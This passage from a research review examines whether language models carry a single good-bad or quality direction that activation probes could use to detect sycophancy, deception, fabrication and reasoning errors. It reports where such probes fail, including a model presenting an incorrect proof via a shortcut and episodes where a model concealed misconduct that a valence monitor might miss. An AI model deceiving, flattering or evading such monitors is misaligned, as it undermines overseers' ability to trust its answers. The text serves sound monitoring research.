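These results strengthen the case for a link between valence and approval, since the vectors came from stories and the choices did not require a "yes". They don't link valence to quality. Steering towards pleasant emotions also makes Claude more sycophantic, which makes its answers worse.

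van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, partly replicated the emotion vectors in two small open models, using nine stories per emotion. The first component's correlation with human valence ratings peaked at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. Each figure comes from the best of at least 31 layers, and the models differed in where valence appeared. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero in the first half of the network and rose sharply afterwards. In Gemma, it was strong in early layers and then fell, almost to zero with one of the two sets of stories.

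The valence direction also changed from layer to layer, so a good–bad direction found at one layer may not work at another. Correlations for arousal were weaker and depended on which model had written the stories, with a best value of 0.45 for Gemma's stories and 0.21 for Apertus's. Van der Ben and colleagues did not test steering, so their replication covers how the vectors are arranged but not how they affect behaviour.

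Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether the vectors represent emotions. People use emotional words to describe situations, so a vector for "desperate" could capture part of a situation, such as being stuck with few options. Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. In some of these tests, steering towards pleasant emotions increased destructive actions, while steering towards unpleasant emotions reduced them. Steering with a vector for perfectionism, which is a character trait rather than an emotion, also reduced them.

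Another test gave the model a theorem it could not prove. The "desperate" score rose during genuine attempts and fell once the model settled on a trivial shortcut. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that an emotion would not turn positive when nothing had been achieved, whereas a representation of the situation would change as soon as the model had a way forward. The argument isn't conclusive, because people can also feel satisfied with a wrong proof. Under either explanation, a valence probe would have given a faulty proof a good score.

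Peiris proposes measuring emotion scores in episodes where the model hid its misconduct. Anthropic had analysed these episodes with a sparse autoencoder and found that features for concealment were active, but did not report emotion scores. If the scores stayed flat, a monitor based on valence would miss that kind of misconduct.

### Moral, grammatical and economic value

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether quality shares a direction with other kinds of good, using sentences in which moral and grammatical value vary independently. They wrote 17 sentences about actions, ranging from donating a kidney to planning an attack, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. About 41 people rated each sentence on each scale, and their moral and grammatical ratings were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05). A second set of 68 sentences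 paired the same actions with an object, such as a watch or a coat, at one of four price levels.

Many models mixed up the scales. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children a grammar score of −3.77, whereas people gave it 8.22. The model gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water with "my retirement saving", but people gave it only 4.95, presumably because "saving" should be "savings".

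The next table shows how strongly a model's ratings of grammar and economic value followed morality. The last column shows how well its economic ratings matched the objects' real prices on a logarithmic scale.

| Model | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Economic ratings and the model's moral ratings | Economic ratings and real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
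| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.92 |

The last four models show almost no entanglement in their ratings, and the same is true of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-OSS-20B. The two GPT-OSS models have open weights, so entanglement isn't a feature of all open models. Model size didn't predict entanglement either. Models from the same family tended to resemble one another, so Cho and colleagues suspect that training methods matter more.

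The economic results are harder to interpret than the grammatical ones. In their prompt, Cho and colleagues asked for the economic value of each sentence, from near $0 to more than $1 million. A model could reasonably have rated the action instead of the watch, because funding clean water does have economic value. They used retail prices as the correct answers and did not ask people to rate economic value, so we don't know whether people would have read the question the same way.

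Cho and colleagues measured the overlap between kinds of good more directly, in a model's activations. They computed a moral direction from 48 good and 48 bad actions, and directions for grammar and economic value from separate sets of contrasting anchors. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, scores on the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.75. Sentences about wrongdoing scored lower on the grammatical direction, but grammatical errors had no significant effect on moral scores. In this model, a probe trained on grammar would therefore wrongly flag well-written accounts of crimes, while a probe trained on morality would be largely unaffected by bad grammar.

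In Qwen2.5-7B, scores for morality and economic value had a correlation of 0.37 at layer 9 but −0.80 at layer 17, and two other models showed a similar reversal. In the middle layers, sentences about better actions therefore tended to score as if they were about cheaper things. If a single good–bad direction explained the correlation, its sign should stay the same across layers.

Cho and colleagues tested whether moral information interferes with the other ratings by reversing the activations' component along the moral direction while the model rated sentences, so that a component of 3 became −3. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the correlation between economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and grammar ratings also improved. Ratings unrelated to value, such as those of animal size, did not change. Ordinary erasure, which sets the component to 0, had no reliable effect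 even on moral ratings. The results therefore support the idea that moral information interferes with other ratings, but they don't show that removing it would fix the problem.

Most of this evidence concerns what a text describes. A model can describe a crime accurately and helpfully, so a direction that responds to the crime doesn't necessarily respond to faults in the model's own answers.

### Harmful and harmless personas

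Anchors in which the model itself behaves well or badly are closer to the failures developers want to detect. Mahadik and Skapars had Llama-3.2-3B play harmful characters, including a spin doctor, a cover-up operator, a flatterer and a cheerleader, and harmless ones, including a fact-checker, a whistleblower and a blunt adviser. Every character answered the same questions, such as whether to disclose a risk nobody had asked about. They averaged the model's activations over each character's answers and computed the principal components of these averages.

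Researchers built one axis for deception, one for sycophancy, and a unified axis from all 13 harmful and 12 harmless characters. For both deception and sycophancy, the first component cleanly separated harmful characters from harmless ones, although the method used no labels. The model's default assistant character fell near the honest group on the deception axis.

Valence can't easily explain this arrangement, because flatterers and cheerleaders are pleasant and blunt critics often aren't. Assent doesn't fit well either, because a cover-up operator, unlike a yes-man, has no particular reason to agree with anyone. Of the directions discussed so far, this one looks most like a quality direction.

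The axis may instead separate frankness from evasion, since all the harmless characters are frank and all the harmful ones either hide unwelcome facts or smooth them over. Researchers could test this by adding a cruel but candid bully and a kind doctor who keeps a patient's secrets. The bully would fall with the original harmful characters if the axis tracks harm, while the doctor would if it tracks frankness.

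Mahadik and Skapars tested the axes on five datasets of deception and five of sycophancy. Without further training, the first component detected both behaviours better than chance on several datasets. They also trained probes on each answer's projections onto the first three components instead of on its full activation. These probes transferred better between most pairs of datasets but sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. On a mixture of deception and sycophancy datasets, the unified axis helped most where ordinary probes had transferred poorly.

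A probe with only a few inputs is less likely to overfit its training data, so having fewer inputs could explain some of the improvement. To check this, Mahadik and Skapars also trained probes on projections onto random directions and onto each dataset's principal components. The unified axis produced larger gains overall. A closer control would use characters that differ in something other than harm, such as formal and informal speakers, because directions derived from them might also be cleaner than the raw activations.

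The tests used only two small models, and some test sets were tiny, the smallest with 22 examples. Results from the second model, Llama-3-8B, are secondary because the researchers had developed the characters and questions with the 3B model. Adding more characters also did not steadily improve the results. If all the characters shared one strong direction, adding more should have helped to average out their specific features.

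A single good–bad persona would also imply that models that behave badly describe themselves as bad. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that this depends on how the model became harmful. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B, each on one of six narrow sets of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Such training can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

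When asked which of two descriptions fitted them, models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice almost always chose the description of a misaligned system. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when given ten attempts at each test question, these last three models gave at least one harmful response to between 65% and 97% of the questions.

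In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the direction for harmful answers was nearly at right angles to the direction for the model's assessment of itself. The angle alone is weak evidence that the model has two separate representations of badness, because truth probes with near-zero cosine similarity have sometimes transferred almost perfectly. Using the harmful-answer direction to predict self-assessments would be a better test.

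### Shared components that are not evaluative

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, found that the activation changes caused by training a model to show different traits shared a large component, whether the traits were good or bad. They trained 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each to show a different trait. Some traits were desirable, such as honesty and humility, and others were undesirable, such as seeking resources for oneself. For each version, they computed a direction by averaging the difference between its activations and the original model's on 50 neutral prompts.

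The 24 directions form 276 pairs, and every pair had a positive cosine similarity, from 0.09 to 0.84. Most of the similarity came from a shared drift, a change in the activations that accompanied training whether the trait was desirable or undesirable. A researcher who had trained only undesirable traits could have mistaken this drift for a common direction for badness. The drift made up about 52% of each direction's length. If the remaining parts of two directions were unrelated, the drift alone would give them a cosine similarity of about 0.52², or 0.27.

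A shared good–bad component should instead point one way for desirable traits and the opposite way for undesirable ones. After removing the drift, Hunter and colleagues found that traits that behaved as opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed in the activations than randomly chosen pairs (p = 0.68). This is evidence against a dominant good–bad direction in these trained versions, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one, or one that appears only when a model responds to a relevant prompt.

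The drift also affected behaviour. In later experiments with three newer models, Hunter and colleagues trained copies on data designed to encourage no particular trait. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, then showed somewhat less care for users and refused slightly fewer harmful requests. Averaged across training on many different traits, its change closely matched the difference between its chat and base versions (ρ = 0.88). Much of the apparent general turn towards bad behaviour may therefore be a partial loss of earlier chat training.

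Their behavioural results don't suggest a single scale from good to bad either. Traits fell into three groups that recurred in all three models. The first group included sycophancy, narcissism, power-seeking and risk-seeking. The second included care for users and agreeableness, and was opposed to punitiveness and spite. The third included honesty, humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics. Training on some desirable traits also increased undesirable ones. Training on cooperation, for example, made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

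Anchors can introduce a shared component in much the same way, although Hunter and colleagues compared trained versions of a model and a probe usually compares texts within one model. If every bad anchor follows an instruction to play a role and every good anchor is an ordinary answer, all the resulting probes will partly detect role-play and so transfer to one another. Mahadik and Skapars reduced this risk by making their harmless examples play roles too. Researchers can also measure such a component by building a probe from anchors that differ in the same incidental way but not in how good or bad they are. If that probe detects the target behaviour nearly as well as the other probes do, transfer among the others is only weak evidence for a good–bad direction.

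## Sycophancy as one direction or several

Cruel or dangerous text is usually both unpleasant and faulty, so it would tend to score low on both a valence direction and a quality direction. Sycophantic text, such as the reply about the business plan, is pleasant but faulty, so it would score high on valence and low on quality. A fuller test could compare two users, one who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and one who correctly believes that it is Canberra.

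| User believes | Reply | Valence | Assent | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | "Brilliant! Yes, it's Sydney." | Pleasant | Agrees | Bad |
| Sydney | "Yes, Sydney." | Neutral | Agrees | Bad |
| Sydney | "Lovely guess, but it's Canberra." | Pleasant | Disagrees | Good |
| Canberra | "Yes, Canberra." | Neutral | Agrees | Good |

Scoring all four replies with a probe would show which column its scores follow. A probe that detected only sycophancy would match the quality column here, so distinguishing it from one that detects general quality also requires testing replies with other failures, such as invented citations.

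### Pleasant emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues found that pleasant emotions make Claude more sycophantic, and the same holds for Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Without steering, Qwen gave sycophantic replies to about 20% of a set of doubtful claims, such as pseudoscience and bad business ideas, and Gemma to about 17%. Adding the average of the vectors for "happy", "loving" and "proud" raised both rates and made the replies warmer.

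Approval-seeking, at least as represented in stories about people who seek approval, doesn't explain why steering along the pleasant direction increases sycophancy. A compliance direction built from these stories has a cosine similarity with the pleasant direction of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.72 in Gemma, and steering along it raised sycophancy to about 80% and 62%, respectively. But after the pleasant component was projected out of the compliance direction, as in INLP, steering Qwen along what remained left sycophancy at about 18%, close to where it started. The pleasant direction still increased sycophancy in both models after its compliance component was removed in the same way. However, a character who craves approval may have little in common with an assistant that agrees too readily. Steering also can't show that ordinary sycophantic replies arise from pleasant emotions.

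### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise share a direction, and compared both with genuine agreement, in which the user's claim is true. Their users were professors asking easy questions, so calling them brilliant was always excessive. They computed a difference of means for each behaviour from activations at the end of the reply.

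In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. These layers mostly encoded whether the model agreed, since a classifier labeled 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine but only 0.2% as disagreements. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 at every layer. If the model represented sycophantic agreement and praise mainly as bad answers, their directions should have been much closer. Low cosine similarity doesn't rule out transfer, as the truth probes showed, but sycophantic agreement was also just as easy to detect after the praise directions were removed from the activations.

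Steering along the directions also seemed to change the behaviours separately. The next table shows the change in the intended behaviour divided by the largest change in either of the other two behaviours, averaged over layers.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 23.1 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.3 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 8.0 | 36.8 |

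The ratios for agreement are less informative than they look because, before steering, the models agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Adding a general agreement direction would have increased sycophantic agreement but not genuine agreement, which was already at its maximum. Subtracting it would have reduced genuine agreement and left sycophantic agreement near zero. The results do rule out a direction that simply favours false answers, since adding that would have reduced genuine agreement.

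A test on common misconceptions avoids most of this problem. Before any direction was subtracted, Qwen3-30B agreed with users' false claims in 49.8% of its answers and with true ones in about 6%. Subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered sycophantic agreement by 4.5 percentage points and genuine agreement by 0.2. The relative falls, 9% and 3%, are much closer together. Subtracting the genuine direction cut genuine agreement by about 15% and sycophantic agreement by less than 1%. A single agreement direction can't produce both patterns, although the effects are small and come from one model.

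### The dual-stance test

Researchers often build a direction against sycophancy by subtracting the mean activation before agreeing replies from the mean activation before disagreeing replies. They then check whether applying it makes the model agree less with users' opinions. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, points out that a direction for disagreement in general would also pass this check.

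Buchan's dual-stance test presents both sides of each topic in separate conversations. For example, one user says cats are better than dogs, and another says the reverse. A model that agrees with both users is probably deferring to them, while a model that agrees with only one may have a stable preference. Llama-3-8B, for example, agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but usually rejected the opposite view. On factual topics, such as whether the Earth is round, one side is true. A direction specific to sycophancy should reduce agreement with both sides of an opinion without changing agreement with the true statement.

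The direction failed this test. On seven topics where the model had agreed with both sides, steering reduced agreement by about nine-tenths from a starting rate of 93%. But it also reduced agreement with well-established facts, which started at 96% and fell by 14%, or by 20% in another of Buchan's breakdowns. The model became less likely to agree that the Earth is round and that the Moon landing was real.

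Buchan argues that the unequal falls also rule out a uniform push towards disagreement, since agreement started at similar rates. But 20 trials per statement can't distinguish a 99.9% rate of agreement with a fact from a 97% rate. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of agreement, log(p/(1 − p)), by 5 for every statement. Agreement would fall from 93% to 8% for an opinion and from 99.9% to 87% for a fact. These falls are close to the measured ones, so the measured falls may differ only because the model's initial log-odds of agreement were higher for facts than for opinions.

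Buchan also found that activations before deferential agreement and before factual agreement varied along largely different directions, although the steering direction overlapped equally with both. The model may distinguish the two kinds of agreement, but a difference in subject could produce the same result, because the deferential examples were mostly about matters of taste and the others about science and history.

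The sycophancy depended on the prompt, which told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. Switching to a neutral prompt reduced agreement on the seven topics from 93% to 5% without any steering. Under the neutral prompt, steering reduced agreement with true facts from 100% to 70%, but the same strength of steering reduced it by only 3% under the casual prompt. The main results come from a compressed version of one model, and steering barely worked in Mistral-7B.

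A probe built from agreeing and disagreeing replies will probably flag correct confirmations as sycophantic, unless the examples of candid replies include honest agreement, as Bajwa and Poesio's did.

### Deference to users and other sources

Agreeing with a user can also be part of the useful habit of revising an answer in light of new information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that factual sycophancy arises when a model gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight in that revision. They took questions that four models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer.

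The models followed this claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than from the user. But they followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so the user still had some special influence. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference, which counts against the idea that they were agreeing to please their audience.

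In another comparison, the model had answered half the questions wrongly, and for those the suggested answer was correct. Across all the questions, Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions and Opus 5 adopted 21%. But Opus 5 was also much less likely to accept suggestions from reliable sources, even when they would have improved its answer. Instructions against sycophancy reduced both kinds of updating.

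Shapira and colleagues found a small set of weights in open models that supported sycophancy. Setting these weights to zero also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, but left most other abilities intact. A probe that detected this shared process would detect more than sycophancy, but it wouldn't separate good responses from bad ones, because the process also helps models accept well-supported corrections.

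### How a stated opinion reaches the answer

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced how the user's opinion passes through attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. They ran each question with and without a statement such as "I believe the answer is (B)", then copied one head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it and checked whether this restored the correct answer.

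In Llama-3.1-8B, information about the user's opinion reached the last token of the prompt around layer 12, several layers before the model retrieved its answer. A few attention heads carried most of this information, and disabling them removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on the plain questions. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same for multiple-choice and open-ended questions, so these heads don't just track the letter of an answer choice.

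When the user asked only "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the original answer and promoted another. A probe trained on stated opinions might therefore miss cases where the model changes its answer because the user expressed simple doubt. The heads in the first group also carry the answer the user prefers, so a probe on their output could detect the user's opinion even when the model doesn't adopt it.

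Genadi and colleagues found that a probe that detects sycophancy well isn't necessarily useful for steering. Their most accurate probe read the main activations of Gemma-3-4B, but steering those activations left the share of correct answers that the model abandoned at about 41%. Steering selected attention heads reduced it to 34%. Steering along a truthfulness direction improved accuracy but didn't stop the model from abandoning correct answers under pressure, which is further evidence that truthfulness and resistance to pressure are partly separate.

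### A direction for giving in

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied how eight models respond to pushback. Each model answered a trivia question, and the user then simply expressed doubt, appealed to authority, showed distress or cited other people's opinions. A flip is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one. The researchers computed the difference between the mean activations before flips and before kept answers, comparing only responses to the same question.

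They had decided in advance to count a direction as usable if its AUROC was at least 0.70 on questions not used to compute it and it beat a test with shuffled labels. The table shows the best layer in each model and how erasing the direction changed the flip rate, in percentage points.

| Model | AUROC | Change in flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.678 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 |
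| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.617 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.720 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.569 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.655 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 |

No model below 7 billion parameters had a usable direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, erasing the direction cut flips by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%, so most of the behaviour must have another source or survive in other directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, erasing the direction had no detectable effect.

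Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's AUROC predicts whether the model uses it, but three models are too few to establish this. In the smallest model, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of erasure runs from −5.9 to +2.1 points. This range includes the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, so erasure may have worked in both models.

Giving in to pushback can also correct a mistake. In Qwen2.5-14B, pushback changed 15% of correct answers to wrong ones and 23% of wrong answers to correct ones. The direction came only from answers that started out correct, so it might also detect these useful corrections.

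Aamir and Bin Adil report five measurement hazards. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed the label of about one conversation in ten. This effect was much larger than in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, probably because small numerical differences can lead the model to write a different answer. Counting withdrawn answers as flips also made distress look more disruptive than simple doubt in Qwen2.5-1.5B, reversing the order found without them.

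Models objected to the premise of some pushback. When a user claimed that the model's friends disagreed, for example, the model might reply that it had no friends. Such replies made up 50–99% of apparent withdrawals, depending on the model. The software for erasure also made Llama-3.1-8B repeat itself in 13% of conversations, compared with under 1% with the software used for the other tests. Finally, a significance threshold designed for whole layers was too strict for individual attention heads and rejected some that passed a more suitable test.

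The choice of anchors adds a confound. Each question appeared only once with each type of pushback, so a flip and a non-flip on the same question always followed different types of pushback. The direction could therefore partly detect the user's wording. Attention heads in the first layer carried some of the signal, which supports this concern because the model has barely begun to process the prompt at that point. But wording probably doesn't explain the whole signal, because directions computed separately for each type of pushback had positive cosine similarities with one another in every model, ranging from 0.10 to 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B.

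### Sycophancy during reasoning

These probes read the activations before the model replied, which may be too early to detect sycophancy. Duszenko trained probes at several points in the written reasoning of four models. Accuracy rose from 55–68% at the end of the prompt to 73–78% by the sentence that committed the model to agreeing with the user. Much of the evidence of sycophancy in these models therefore develops as they write.

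The probes distinguished sentences that led to sycophantic answers from those that led to correct ones with 74–85% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups). Duszenko also compared probes with a word-frequency classifier, using a looser definition that included sentences with weaker effects.

| Model | Activation probe | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
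| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

The Llama probe clearly detected something that word frequencies missed, but in Falcon, word frequencies were more informative than the probe. Falcon combines two kinds of layer, and Duszenko suggests that it stores the signal in components that the probes didn't read. Probing those components would test this. For the two Qwen models, the probes had a clearer advantage, 3 to 5 percentage points, on the sentences with the strongest effects.

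Even the Llama result might overstate how well the probe works on new conversations. The model's 1,462 sycophantic sentences came from only 101 conversations, so a random split by sentence could put parts of the same conversation in both the training and test data.

### Shared and separate parts

Baez and colleagues found the same contrast between models with steering as with probes. Their steering directions for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the opinion direction could change the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual direction could change it by only 19. Steering with the two separate directions reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, while steering with a single combined direction reduced it to 14%.

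In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) looked for different kinds of sycophancy based on motive. They told Gemma-2 to play characters who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Probes identified the character perfectly from layer 14 onwards, whereas a language model that read only the replies was right 57.8% of the time. But the prompt still contained the instruction to play the character, which the probes could detect. Transfer to situations without such instructions is better evidence. Accuracy there reached 81.7%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three motives, after a correction for the average difference between the two settings.

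Jain and colleagues also found a dominant direction shared by all three motives. They measured every character against a neutral one, so this direction could represent an instruction to be accommodating, much as the drift in Hunter and colleagues' experiments occurred with training on any trait. Removing the directions for individual motives barely changed the model's output, which suggests that the model also represents the motives elsewhere.

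On balance, the evidence supports several narrower signals that overlap to different degrees in different models. When sycophantic behaviours share a signal, agreement or openness to new information often explains it at least as well as quality does. Truth probes also fail to detect sycophantic lies in chat models, which is evidence against a strong quality direction. The main evidence for such a direction is the persona axis that placed flatterers with other harmful characters, though that axis might separate frankness from evasion. A weaker quality direction remains possible because none of these sycophancy experiments tested its probe on a failure that involves no user opinion, such as an invented citation.

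## Fabrication and reasoning errors

A model can invent a citation or make a calculation error when the user has given no opinion to agree with, so probes for these failures can't succeed by detecting agreement. But a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones could still be detecting that the statement is false, that the model is unsure, that it lacks the knowledge, or that a reasoning step failed.

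A model can make a false statement without seeming unsure. In *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025), Mistral-7B gave A. A. Milne's year of birth as 1892 instead of 1882, and a probe for predicting errors ranked this answer among those most likely to be right. The same probe gave a very low score for correctness to the model's correct answer about the actor Jim Carter, so a model can also seem unsure when it is right.

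In a more extreme case, the model lacks the knowledge altogether. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) asked Llama-3-8B about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which doesn't exist, and the model listed headaches and facial pain. A reasoning step can fail even when the model has every fact it needs. In an example from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a farmer's cows give 260 litres of milk a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 to get the total for a week.

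### Predicting errors from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues recorded activations in six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer. For each model, they took the difference between the mean activations for trivia questions it got right and those it got wrong, then tested this direction on other subjects.

They compared it with a classifier that had no access to the model's activations. This classifier used sentence embeddings from OpenAI, which are made by a separate model that turns each question into a vector of 3,072 numbers. An embedding reflects a question's subject and wording, so the classifier could learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. They also asked each model how confident it was. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

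| Test questions | Trivia direction | Question embeddings | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

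On trivia, the embeddings did better than the activations in five of the six models, which means that much of a model's success there can be predicted from the question. The activations usually did better on the other factual sets, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a transferable signal that is absent from the question's meaning.

However, the two methods also used different classifiers. The embedding classifier was a logistic regression, which can fit the quirks of trivia questions more closely than a difference of means. A more flexible classifier on the same embeddings did better on trivia and worse on the other factual sets, so fitting trivia closely probably explains part of the gap. Using a difference of means on the embeddings as well would make the comparison fairer.

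The trivia direction transferred to simple sums such as 5 plus 2 but not to word problems that take several steps. A general "this will go wrong" direction should have worked on both. The activations did contain some information about success on word problems, since a direction trained on GSM8K classified 65–67% of cases correctly, while the trivia direction managed about 50%. The trivia direction therefore seems to detect whether the model can recall an answer, which it could also do for simple sums.

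This doesn't rule out a general direction that appears later, because the model has not yet made its mistake at the end of a word problem. The models also received no special prompt to reason, and they solved only 11–44% of the word problems. Testing activations from written reasoning would be more informative.

Some models answered "I don't know", which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted as wrong. The activations before these answers lay even further towards the wrong end of the direction than those before actual errors. If the direction represented the quality of the coming answer, they should have lain closer to the correct end than those before errors, because admitting ignorance is usually better than inventing an answer. The researchers suggest that the direction tracks confidence.

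### Real and invented subjects

To isolate missing knowledge, Ardoin and colleagues wrote questions about real and invented things in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins and laws. They found a few dimensions that captured much of the variation in the activations and trained classifiers on these to tell the two kinds apart. The classifier trained on celebrities was right on 92–99% of questions in every other category. The one trained on medical questions was right on only 50–58% of questions in the other categories, although classifiers trained on most other categories worked well on medical questions. They point out that their method chooses dimensions without using the labels, so it can pick up variation unrelated to whether the subject is real.

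A control experiment used questions that needed no knowledge about the subject, such as "What is the last letter of 'Marie Curie'?" A classifier trained on these questions performed close to chance on the original ones, so the original probe wasn't simply detecting unfamiliar names.

Steering along the celebrity direction also changed how often the model fabricated in other categories. Steering one way led the model to reply that Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder appeared to be fictional, and steering the other way led it to invent different symptoms. Moderate steering mostly left answers about real subjects intact. This is good evidence that the direction affects fabrication, but a monitor based on it could also flag an honest reply that the disorder doesn't exist, because the labels marked whether the subject was real, not whether the model made something up.

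### How much one direction explains

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied how much of a hallucination probe's success comes from the difference of means. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets that supply factual and hallucinated answers to the same prompts. The next table gives average AUROCs for linear probes given different parts of the activations.

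| Information available to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means only | 0.834 |
| Difference of means and four other dimensions | 0.891 |
| Everything, no penalty on large weights | 0.928 |
| Everything, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Everything except the difference of means | 0.499 |

The first figure, 0.834, supports the idea that one direction carries most of the signal. Its improvement over guessing is 78% of the unpenalised probe's, calculated as (0.834 − 0.5)/(0.928 − 0.5).

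The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks because, as with LEACE, a linear probe can no longer separate the classes once the difference of means is removed. The score would fall to about 0.5 even if the signal had been spread across hundreds of dimensions.

Lee and colleagues also built twelve alternatives that were more complicated than the penalised logistic regression. The best of the eleven scored on the same test reached 0.890, well below the logistic regression's 0.952. The twelfth had no comparable score because it was a method for transferring probes between datasets. A small neural network matched the logistic regression, which suggests that little of the signal in these datasets is non-linear.

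But the direction differed between datasets. Differences of means from two datasets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.12, compared with 0.85 for two halves of one dataset, each covering different subjects. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. The two halves also share a format and a way of writing false answers, though, so a probe that relied on these features would show the same pattern.

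Probes also transferred poorly between these datasets. Even when adapted with 500 examples from the new dataset, a probe in Mistral-7B averaged only 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on that dataset. Transfer was worse in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), where probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, scored 0.18–0.47 on the hallucination dataset HaluEval. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99.

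The direction also failed on answers that a model wrote itself. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.477 on such answers to TruthfulQA questions, although a probe had scored 0.943 on the supplied answers. Most monitors would have to check a model's own answers, so a high score on supplied ones is weak evidence of how useful a probe would be.

### Reasoning errors or difficult problems

Yuan and colleagues trained logistic regression probes to predict whether a model's final answer was wrong, using activations at the end of its own written solutions to 100 maths problems. On other problems, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 across five models. It was highest for Qwen2.5-3B, which had rated its confidence at an average of 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

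After only the first step of a solution, the probe scored 0.79, while a classifier based on the words in that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its own errors but hides them. But when the probe predicts failure before the mistake has happened, it can't be detecting the mistake. It may be detecting that the problem is hard.

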